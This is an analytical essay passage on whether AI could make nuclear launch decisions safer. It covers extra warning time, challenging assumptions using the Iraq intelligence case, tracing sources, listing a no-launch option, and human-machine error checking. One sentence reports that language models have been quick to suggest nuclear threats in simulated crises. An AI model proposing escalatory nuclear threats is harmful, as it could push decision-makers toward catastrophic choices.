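Many human mistakes in a nuclear crisis come from a lack of time, an unquestioned assumption or an option that nobody mentions. Launch decisions would become safer if AI could give leaders more time and point out these assumptions and options, and if leaders used that help. Horowitz, Lin and War on the Rocks all present versions of this argument alongside their warnings.

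Horowitz suggests that recognizing a missile launch faster could give a leader more time to think carefully. Lin adds that AI could help officers resolve conflicting signals sooner. In Blair's timetable, the warning teams have about three minutes between the first satellite detection and their verdict. If AI made their work instantaneous, the president would have about ten minutes to decide instead of seven. That would be a substantial gain, but the president would spend the extra minutes deliberating before ground radars could provide a second kind of evidence, at about minute ten. The gain would vanish if, as Kimball fears, armed forces used AI to work faster.

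AI may be more useful for challenging assumptions in a crisis that lasts days or weeks. Had language models existed in 2002, an intelligence service could have asked one to make the best case that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. This would have cost little, and no analyst would have had to risk a career by making the case. Schneier and Sanders point out that one can also ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and compare the answers, which no human colleague would tolerate. At the European Leadership Network's workshop, AI tools sometimes exposed a hidden assumption.

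Analysts may still dismiss a good counterargument, however. When inspectors reported their findings on the aluminium tubes, CIA analysts suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors, and they could have dismissed a machine's objections more easily. A model that had read only the agencies' own reports would also have reproduced their bias. It would have been more useful for the routine work of tracing each claim about mobile laboratories to its origin. A note that virtually all of the evidence came from one man whom the CIA had never met might have persuaded analysts more than an eloquent case for the other side, and they could have checked it against their files.

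Lin's criteria for safer uses of AI support this preference. He considers a use less risky if mistakes have small consequences, if people have time to review the output, if they can compare it with a known truth, and if the rest of the system can work without the AI. Tracing sources meets most of these conditions, while judging an enemy's intentions during an attack warning meets almost none.

AI could also draw attention to options that people have left out. Planners could use it to prepare non-nuclear responses that they would otherwise have no time to work out, but they would have to review what it added, because language models have been quick to suggest nuclear threats in simulated crises. The most valuable addition is an explicit option for the president not to launch, which planners can include without AI. In the survey experiment by Weiner and her colleagues, more people chose not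 to launch when that option was listed.

AI could also have benefits outside the launch decision. Lin thinks it could improve the continuous screening of people who work with nuclear weapons by flagging signs of financial trouble, addiction or misconduct for a human to review. It could also help recognise people authorised to enter a weapons site. These uses could reduce the risk of theft or sabotage, but not the risk from an impaired president, who does not undergo this screening. Scharre and Depp add that AI could make a country's ability to retaliate more resilient, which would reduce the pressure to launch on warning.

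Shanahan accepts that people will always be fallible and that AI will match or exceed them at more and more military tasks, but he denies that AI is therefore always the right answer. Comparing average error rates can mislead, because people and machines may fail on different occasions. If they do, a person and a machine working together could catch errors that either would miss alone. To catch them, the person must examine the evidence before seeing the machine's answer, or at least without relying on it. If the machine summarises the evidence first, the person will repeat its errors.

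Some countries would benefit more than others. Horowitz expects governments confident that they could retaliate after an attack to be more careful with AI, and thinks that more vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation. A vulnerable country would gain the most from a few extra minutes of reliable warning. It would also have the strongest reason to install a warning system before anyone knew whether it was reliable, and would be the least able to wait if the system reported an attack.
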